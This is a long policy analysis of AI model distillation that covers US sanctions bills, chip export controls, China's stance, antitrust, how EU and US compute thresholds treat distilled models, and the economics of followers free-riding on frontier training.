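Just Security defends leaving penalties to the president's discretion. A president who can delay sanctions, or offer to drop them if a company stops distilling, has leverage that automatic penalties would remove. The Senate bill's waiver would restore some of that leverage, but the president would have to justify each waiver to Congress, which is politically harder than not acting. The bill's text makes penalties mandatory, although the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty describes it as one that would "authorize" them.

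### The Entity List decision and the defence bill

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Distillation may not have been the panel's reason for including DeepSeek, since American officials have other complaints about the company. The administration's decision still supports the case for mandatory penalties, because it shows that a president may decline to impose a penalty even after officials have approved it.

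In April, an analyst suggested in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that Trump might not want to upset President Xi before a planned visit to Beijing. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still taken no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. Zhou adds that David Sacks, who had accused DeepSeek in 2025, suggested that better technical defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

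H.R. 8283 also seems to have stalled. In June FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it every year. The House passed its version of that bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

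On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). All three concern chips or chipmaking equipment, and neither distillation bill is among them. Congress had not yet released the final text, so it could still include something on distillation.

The Senate's version of the defence bill does mention distillation, but for a different purpose. Section 1651 would forbid the Pentagon to buy or use models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would also forbid models "substantially derived" from theirs, including through distillation. This could cover American research models such as Raoof and colleagues' best coding agents, which they made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on sessions from Zhipu's GLM models. The *China FIREWALL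 Act*, introduced on 1 October, would extend a ban on Chinese models to the whole federal government and to software built on those models.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another, milder proposal in Congress, an October bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against foreign distillation. Unlike sanctions, guidance would not require the government to prove who was responsible for a campaign.

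### Chip controls

Restricting chips hinders distillers much less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, reinforcement learning or serving the finished model to customers. In the earlier example, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of answers took 16,000 chip-hours, or 22 chips running for a month, and export controls are unlikely to keep a Chinese company from getting that many. Pretraining the same model took 2.4 million chip-hours, or more than 3,000 chips for a month.

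Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. IAPS complained that NSTM-4 ignored this route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The December defence bill would go further, with three additions. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling chips as powerful as its Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months, and it also addresses remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

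Reuters notes that distillation could make chip controls less effective. Stricter controls may slow Chinese progress overall but still increase attempts at distillation, because a developer short of compute has more reason to buy an American model's answers.

### China's position

At the Chengdu talks in July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators. They warned that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual-property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Chinese side considers distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting only against such theft.

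A model's answers may be neither copyrighted nor trade secrets, so China could keep its word without acting against distillation. American negotiators might get further by asking Beijing to act against the use of false identities and the evasion of access controls, which China's unfair-competition law already restricts.

China's industrial policy gives it a reason not to condemn distillation in general. In January, Chinese agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that encourages the technique. A small model that inspects parts on a production line costs much less to run than a frontier model.

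The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs. This gives China a reason to limit its dependence on American models, even if it rejects the American complaints.

### Objections to the bills

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports H.R. 8283 but thinks its definition relies too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid many things that endanger nobody. If Anthropic widened its ban on training, more foreigners could face federal penalties without a vote in Congress.

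Suppose a German university group opens an OpenAI account in its own name and trains a small tutoring model on 1,000 of GPT's answers. If the model competes with OpenAI's products, the group has broken OpenAI's terms and meets the definition, which sets no minimum scale and does not require deception. The House bill would let officials leave the group off the Entity List, but the Senate bill would require them to add it once the assessment had identified it, unless the president granted a waiver.

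Maldonado would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would still cover most of what Anthropic alleges, since the campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts. It would miss a developer that distils on a large scale under its own name, but the provider can identify that developer, close its account and sue it.

Maldonado also worries that the evidence behind the public list would probably come from the companies that complained. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security sees the list and the reports to Congress as an improvement on existing practice, because officials often base sanctions and Entity List decisions on secret records. Even if they are an improvement, an accused company might never see the account records used against it, because the bills forbid officials to publish a provider's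 confidential information without the provider's permission. Allowing purpose to be inferred from traffic makes this more serious, because honest benchmark testing can look just like distillation.

Lambert argues in *The Distillation Panic* that broad rules could restrict ordinary research, which uses distillation constantly. Both bills exclude training that the model's owner permits, but this lets the owner decide which research is legitimate. Maldonado proposes explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Congress could add this without weakening either bill much, as long as the protection excluded people who lie about who they are.

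Sanctions could also affect American companies. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers had links to a listed laboratory. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would also raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models, and recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption. It also cites an analysis of a problem that sanctions can't easily solve, which is that once one laboratory publishes a distilled model's weights or methods, other Chinese laboratories can learn from them without contacting an American provider.

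IAPS, by contrast, wants a tougher bill in which Congress would declare that any company identified as an attacker has taken part in significant trade-secret theft. This would make it easier to sanction those companies under a 2022 law, and would avoid the uncertainty about whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. But a company could then be punished for trade-secret theft without proof that a secret existed.

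### Antitrust law and shared warnings

Neither bill settles how far antitrust law lets providers compare their records of suspected distillers. Courts would usually judge such an exchange under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. According to Just Security, sharing narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably pass this test. But a company's lawyers have to decide case by case what it can share, while distillers can change accounts within hours.

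Cybersecurity companies once faced the same antitrust concerns about sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and a year later Congress gave such sharing legal protection. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation, which they could issue without waiting for Congress.

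H.R. 8283 would let companies send warnings confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it doesn't protect companies that share them with each other. IAPS would have officials study the legal barriers to such sharing before recommending changes. Any protection should probably exclude prices, customer lists and product plans. Otherwise, three companies that already have similar bans on building competitors could use a security agreement to coordinate on much besides security.

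### Why the laws count compute

A law on dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before their release. Legislators in Europe and the United States chose training compute as the criterion because a developer can calculate it in advance and because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability, because a student model can gain abilities that its own training compute would not have given it.

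The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

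The laws differ in what computation they count. The EU counts all computation intended to improve a model before its release, and the AI Act's recitals name pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The computation a teacher model uses to generate answers for training a student therefore counts toward the student's total. The computation used to train the teacher probably does not, since its purpose was to improve the teacher.

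California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. An API customer who distills a teacher model doesn't change it, so the teacher's training compute isn't counted either.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Below that threshold, the original developer keeps the legal duties for the model.

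### One student model under three laws

Suppose a company downloads the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model from the earlier example, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. It buys 200 billion tokens of answers from a closed teacher, keeps the best 40 billion and trains on them three times. Suppose also that the teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the answers requires

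2 × 400 × 10⁹ × 200 × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Training on the 40 billion tokens adds 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The whole distillation therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, most of it on the teacher's computers.

| Test | Compute counted | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: new provider through modification | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 36% |
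| California: frontier model | 3.5–3.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | under 4% |
| New York, as amended: frontier model | 3.5–3.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | under 4% |

The student falls below every threshold. In the EU, the company would not even count as the provider of a new general-purpose model. To reach that threshold with the same method, it would have to buy about 1.3 trillion tokens of answers, nearly as many as the lowest estimate for Alibaba's traffic from May to July. It would also have trouble doing the calculation, because companies such as Anthropic don't publish the size of their models.

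If distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of four, which is consistent with Epoch AI's guess, the student would perform like a model trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but well below the American ones. The factor is probably too high for general knowledge and too low for mathematics. Better training methods can have the same effect without distillation. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below all these thresholds.

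The result would change in California if the teacher were an open-weight model and the company fine-tuned it directly instead of training another model on its answers. California's count would then begin at 2 × 10²⁶, so the modified model would be a frontier model however little compute the company added. The EU would still not treat the company as a new provider, because the modification would use far less than a third of the original training compute.

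Thresholds do reach some distillers. A company that pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold even before counting any distillation. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, including a Chinese one, and their exemptions for open-source developers don't cover models with systemic risk. So the laws mainly miss smaller student models, though US laws also miss fairly large ones.

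### Writing distillation into the threshold

New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments that aligned the law with California's apparently dropped this clause.

The clause would have done little about outside distillers anyway. In the example, fine-tuning costs about $32,000, and the computation for the teacher's answers costs perhaps $225,000 at the same chip prices and efficiency. The total just passes $5 million only if it includes the $4.8 million that Alibaba spent on pretraining. The bill also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so a student as large as its teacher would not have been covered. It also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million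 on training frontier models. The clause was much better suited to a company such as OpenAI making "mini" versions of its own models than to an API customer.

A legislature could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The student in the example would then cross all the thresholds, but so would s1, a model trained on 1,000 of Gemini's answers, if Gemini's training compute was large enough. Counting only a share of the teacher's compute would avoid this, but nobody knows how to calculate that share, since the same number of answers can greatly improve one student and make another worse.

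Testing what a model can do is a more direct solution. The AI Act already allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering its benchmark results, size, training data and number of users. The Commission could therefore regulate an unusually capable student without proving that its developer had distilled anything. But someone has to notice the model and test it first, and if its weights are public, people may have downloaded it by then. California has no equivalent power, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027.

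## Can a permissive jurisdiction live off frontier training done elsewhere?

A distilled model can fall below every compute threshold in current law, and American providers struggle to enforce their terms abroad. A government could therefore tolerate distillation and leave companies in other countries to pay for frontier training. How long that could work depends on what local developers still have to supply themselves and how those companies respond.

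### Free-riding on research

A free-rider benefits from something without helping to pay for it. Research attracts free-riders because new knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to reuse. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave this as one reason competitive markets may do too little research. Inventors can't stop others from learning from their inventions, so they capture only part of the value and may decide that the next project isn't worth the cost.

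Distillers usually pay for the teacher model's answers, but the price covers almost none of the cost of the research behind it. Using Epoch AI's data, Wildeford and Bearman estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $18 billion on research compute between 2024 and early 2026.

### When a leader stops investing

A simple calculation shows what matters to the leader. Suppose it spends F to develop a model and then earns R a month from it, after paying for the computers that serve customers. The model stays on sale for L months, until a better one replaces it. A follower launches a similar model t months after the leader, at a cost of sF, where s is the follower's cost as a share of the leader's. From then on, the leader loses a fraction d of its monthly income. Its profit is

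profit = R·L − d·R·(L − t) − F

The middle term is the loss to the follower. In the hypothetical cases below, the leader earns $1 billion a month and sells the model for 12 months.

| Case | Development cost F | Follower's lag t | Income lost, d | Profit without follower | Profit with follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6 billion | 4 months | 30% | $6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Faster follower | $6 billion | 1 month | 30% | $6 billion | $2.7 billion |
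| Severe undercutting | $6 billion | 4 months | 80% | $6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Costlier model | $10 billion | 4 months | 30% | $2 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Costlier model, slower follower | $10 billion | 8 months | 30% | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |

The leader stops investing when it expects to lose more to the follower than the profit it would have made without one. In the starting case, that happens only if the follower takes more than 75% of the leader's income. A leader with thin margins is much more vulnerable, and whether its model is worth building can depend on a few extra months of lead.

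The follower's cost share s determines whether a follower enters the market, though it doesn't appear in the leader's profit. Suppose s is 10% and the follower, which charges low prices, earns $150 million a month. It spends $600 million and takes in $1.2 billion over the remaining eight months. If it had to pay the full $6 billion, it would lose $4.8 billion and wouldn't start.

These figures overstate the harm from distillation if the follower could have built a competing model anyway. If the follower would have needed seven months to do so without the leader's outputs, the leader would have lost $1.5 billion even without distillation, so distillation accounts for $0.9 billion of the $2.4 billion loss. Anthropic's losses would also be limited to customers outside China who switch to a Chinese model.

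So far, leading companies have kept investing. Epoch AI expects them soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. They evidently still expect to earn enough despite the followers, though nobody knows how much more they would have invested had there been no followers.

### What a follower still has to supply

A developer needs more than answers from a teacher model. The table compares China's leading developers with a hypothetical small haven that has money but no AI industry of its own. The second column summarises evidence from Chinese companies, and the third is inference.

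| Input | China's leading developers | A small haven |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | pretrain their own | downloads one |
| Prompts and task environments | collect prompts from users and build environments | has to buy or write most of them |
| Chips for reinforcement learning | own some and rent others abroad | rents nearly all |
| Chips for serving users | have too few for their many users | may have enough for domestic use |
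| Researchers | hire mostly at home | recruits abroad |
| Teacher model | use closed and open-weight models | can use open-weight models |

A task environment is a setting, such as a copy of a program with its tests, in which a model can attempt a job and software can check the result. Reinforcement learning needs many of these environments, and a teacher model's finished answers don't replace them.

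Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, gives an idea of the cost of the other inputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token, and 45 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The usual approximation gives

6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H800's theoretical speed, that would cost about $16 million. A small rich country could easily afford it. It was also Thinking Machines' first major training effort, so a newcomer can pretrain a capable model without years of practice. But the $16 million leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and the company had Nvidia's newest chips.

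The company then ran reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts at tasks. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, generating the attempts and learning from them would take about 10²³ FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If the chips ran at 10% of their theoretical speed, this stage would cost about $550,000, or $5.5 million if the attempts were ten times longer, as they might be for coding agents. The length and the efficiency are both guesses, but the final training run is again unlikely to be the obstacle for a small state.

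Serving users is a continuing expense. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists eight Nvidia B300 chips as enough to run one full copy of the model, or four for a compressed version. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a price index that put a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, eight cost about $504,000 a year. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Inkling, but in compressed form it should also fit on eight. One copy can answer many people at once, so a hundred copies, at $50 million a year, might serve a small country's government and main industries, but they would not serve the world.

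Researchers may be harder to get than chips. Epoch AI estimates that early-career research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so a team of 50 would cost about $17.5 million a year. The team would also need people who know how to make a large training run succeed, and leading companies pay them far more.

A haven's tolerance for distillation supplies none of these inputs except the teacher's answers, which are already fairly cheap.

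### What happened when teachers and chips became harder to get

Two Chinese companies have recently had less access to both American models and foreign chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters story from 26 November. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead.

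Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times, one source partly blamed the safeguards for the delay. Zhipu still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around mid-2027.

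This suggests that a follower is limited more by chips than by access to frontier models' answers. Without foreign chips, Moonshot would still have its staff, its base models and the answers it has already collected. Fine-tuning on those answers takes few chips, and Moonshot could still distil open-weight models. If distillation accounted for most of its progress, losing foreign chips shouldn't double the time between releases. The delays to GLM-5.5 suggest the same, since the safeguards seem to have contributed to a delay of a month or so, while the chip rule could add several more months.

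But the evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off that hasn't happened. Some of the chips are also for serving customers rather than research. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company mainly wanted capacity to answer users' requests, though it also asked about training clusters.

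Both companies have found partial substitutes. Zhipu has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. A large state with its own developers can respond to a shortage in these ways, but a small haven that only fine-tunes other people's models probably can't.

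### A small haven can start from open weights

A small haven may not need covert access to Claude or GPT. It can download Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, whose developer has already paid for pretraining, reinforcement learning and any distillation. By Raschka's measure, a country that trained nothing could use a model only about three months behind the best ones on sale.

By the earlier calculation, its development cost is close to zero. Adding Claude's answers might improve the model in a few fields but would also bring the legal risks of using fake accounts. In experiments by Raoof and colleagues, four Chinese open-weight teachers produced better coding students than OpenAI's Codex did, so a haven that wanted to train its own models might lose little by using only open teachers.

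Russia already uses this route. Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models offline for tasks such as analysing intelligence. Sanctions keep Russia from developing frontier models independently, but it can run these models without an API account that a provider could close.

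A permissive jurisdiction's main weakness is that it depends on companies elsewhere to keep releasing models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the same dependence among Western users of Chinese models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their strongest models, existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind. The essay cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models but have not made a final decision.

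Companies also change their release policies for commercial reasons. Epoch AI notes that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and Meta has gone back and forth. A small haven has little influence over these decisions. If China lost access to every foreign teacher model, it could still pretrain its own, but a haven without that ability would be left with the last weights it had downloaded.

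### American developers that learn from Chinese models

Open weights also carry abilities back to the United States. Thinking Machines Lab states that it began Inkling's post-training by fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports the same. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company released the finished model's weights so that others could build on them.

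Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude in the same month as that report. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling through Kimi. But nobody has shown that Moonshot did this for K2.5, and Thinking Machines says Inkling's fine-tuning used only a small fraction of the post-training compute, with most of the rest going to reinforcement learning.

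Sequoia Capital notes that Thinking Machines could lawfully train on Kimi's outputs, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it to do the same with GPT or Claude. American start-ups may therefore have to wait for a Chinese developer to release a model with abilities that first appeared in an American one. The same essay reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

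A competitor in the leader's own country can therefore benefit from distillation abroad without breaking any rules. A campaign against a few Chinese companies also won't recover all of the leader's lost income, because the published weights remain available to everyone.

### How a leader can withhold the teacher

A leader can respond by releasing its models later, selling them only to customers it has vetted, or offering them only inside its own products. The next table applies the earlier calculation to each option, with a development cost of $6 billion. All the assumptions are hypothetical.

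| Leader's choice | Assumption | Profit if follower takes 30% | Profit if follower takes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 4-month lag | $3.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Release 3 months later | 9 months of sales, 4-month lag | $1.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| Sell to verified customers only | keeps 80% of income, 8-month lag | $2.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Sell own products only | keeps 60% of income, 10-month lag | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |

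In this example, the leader does best by selling openly unless the follower takes about half of its income or more. Beyond that point, it does better by restricting sales, which loses it a fifth of its customers but gains it four months.

Delay alone always leaves the leader worse off in this calculation, because each month of waiting costs it more in sales than it saves in losses to the follower. Delay can still make sense if the leader gets enough value from using the model privately. If the follower takes 30%, private use would have to be worth more than $700 million a month. That value may grow, since Epoch AI expects leading companies to speed up their own research by running more copies of the best models than their competitors can.

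Anthropic has delayed and restricted releases. Its staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match the model's ECI score in late December, more than eight months after the announcement. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind the models on general sale. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a forecast and the second is retrospective, but they fit the idea that followers take longer to match a model they can't query.

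Distillation may not have been Anthropic's reason, though. scaling01 thinks American companies are holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about cyber and weapons-related abilities. The same article suggests that Claude Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos. If so, Anthropic offers Mythos to fewer customers than the model distilled from it, which limits what an outside distiller can learn.

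Selling only finished products, such as a coding agent without an API, would cost the most. Software companies that build on the API would have to leave, and many would probably move to Kimi or GLM, which would increase the followers' income. This restriction also wouldn't fully protect the model, because a distiller could record the products' output.

A company that restricts access on its own also gives up more income than the protection is worth, because developers can switch to other companies' models, as Moonshot reportedly did with Google's and Meta's. Suppose Anthropic gave up 20% of its income by checking its customers, but the follower switched to another teacher model and stayed only four months behind. In the milder case, Anthropic's profit would fall from $3.6 billion to about $1.7 billion, and its competitors might gain the customers it turned away. Restrictions work much better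 if every company with a strong model adopts them, but an agreement among companies on whom to refuse raises antitrust problems.

Sequoia Capital proposes that frontier companies instead sell training rights to verified Western and allied firms. They could limit these rights to particular skills and to models somewhat behind the frontier. They would then earn something from copying that they now forbid. But the proposal would also let buyers publish the weights of their student models. Chinese developers could download those weights as easily as anyone else, and the price of a licence would have to reflect that.

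### Could tolerating distillation keep rivals behind?

Kevin Xu suggests in Interconnected that letting some distillation happen "may not be a bad idea" for a country that wants to keep a competitor behind. A model that only imitates its teacher shouldn't become more capable than the teacher. A company that can buy good examples cheaply also has less reason to build the data industry that Xu says China lacks.

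The calculation shows when this would work. Suppose a leader that tolerates distillation loses $2.4 billion to a follower on each of three successive models, or $7.2 billion in total. If it cuts the follower off, the follower's lag rises from four months to eight on the first model, and the loss falls to $1.2 billion. By the second model, the follower has built its own supply of data and its lag is back to four months. By the third, it is only two months behind, because its own data suit its models better. The leader then loses $6.6 billion in total, saving $0.6 billion. Checking customers could easily cost more than that in lost sales.

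But this result holds only if the cut-off eventually makes the follower stronger. If the follower merely returned to a four-month lag, the saving would double, and if it never fully recovered, the saving would be larger still. There is no evidence yet about which would happen.

Distillation can also support a follower's own work instead of replacing it. Raoof and colleagues found that a teacher's examples can make later reinforcement learning more productive, and Wildeford and Bearman add that better coding agents help a company build its next model. A distiller could use a teacher to catch up and then continue alone. Xu partly accepts this, writing that hardworking students overtake the teacher "whether the teacher keeps teaching or not", because people still build the models.

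### If frontier states paused training

No frontier state has paused AI training, so the effect of a pause on followers can only be inferred. Suppose the United States and its allies stopped training more capable models but let companies keep selling existing ones. A Chinese developer that was five ECI points behind and gaining 13.8 points a year, Moonshot's rate in mid-2026, would catch up in a little over four months.

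After that, imitation would add little. A student can still learn from several teachers with different strengths, and it can reach the same ability in a smaller, cheaper model. But a developer that only copied would stop improving near the level of the best model it could query. If regulation kept the strongest models off the market, that limit would be lower, near the level of the best model still on sale.

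Reinforcement learning could further improve the follower's model. R1-Zero learned competition mathematics this way, and Inkling is a more recent example.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 (one of the teachers) | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 76.8% | 77.6% | 95.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 84.6% |
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | 64.0% | 74.1% | 83.3% |
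| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.9% | 87.2% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 50.2% | 46.0% | 64.5% |

Inkling outperformed Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, at command-line tasks and tool use but not on the science and expert questions. So a student can surpass a teacher at some tasks after enough training of its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Inkling also had its own pretraining and learned from other models. Claude Fable 5, which was stronger than both, was also evidence that such abilities were within reach. A follower that had caught up with a paused frontier would have no stronger model as evidence and would have to find out for itself what works next.

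It would also need more and more compute. Inkling's score on a set of reasoning tests rose with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 30 million to 300 million attempts would add only as many points as going from 3 million to 30 million. On the earlier assumptions, 300 million attempts would cost $5.5 million if they were short and $55 million if they were long. A large company or some small states could pay this, but they would also need new tasks hard enough for the model to learn from.

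The follower's lead would depend on how much of its earlier progress came from its own work. If half of Moonshot's 13.8 points a year did, it would be about seven points ahead of the paused American frontier a year after catching up. If only a tenth did, it would be about one point ahead, which is within the margin of error.

A pause would put much more pressure on China than on small havens. If China kept training and publishing models, small havens could keep downloading better ones whatever their own laws allowed. If China joined the pause, a haven would have the last published weights and could improve on them only with enough chips, researchers and tasks of its own.

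All three might become easier to find under a pause. After the American rule of November 2026 shut Chinese companies out of some foreign data centres, The Business Times reported that Asian operators were approaching American customers to replace them. Operators with idle chips would similarly look for new customers under a pause, and researchers would look for places to continue their work. Unless the pause also covered chip rental, a permissive jurisdiction could then attract frontier training itself and would no longer need to rely on training done elsewhere.
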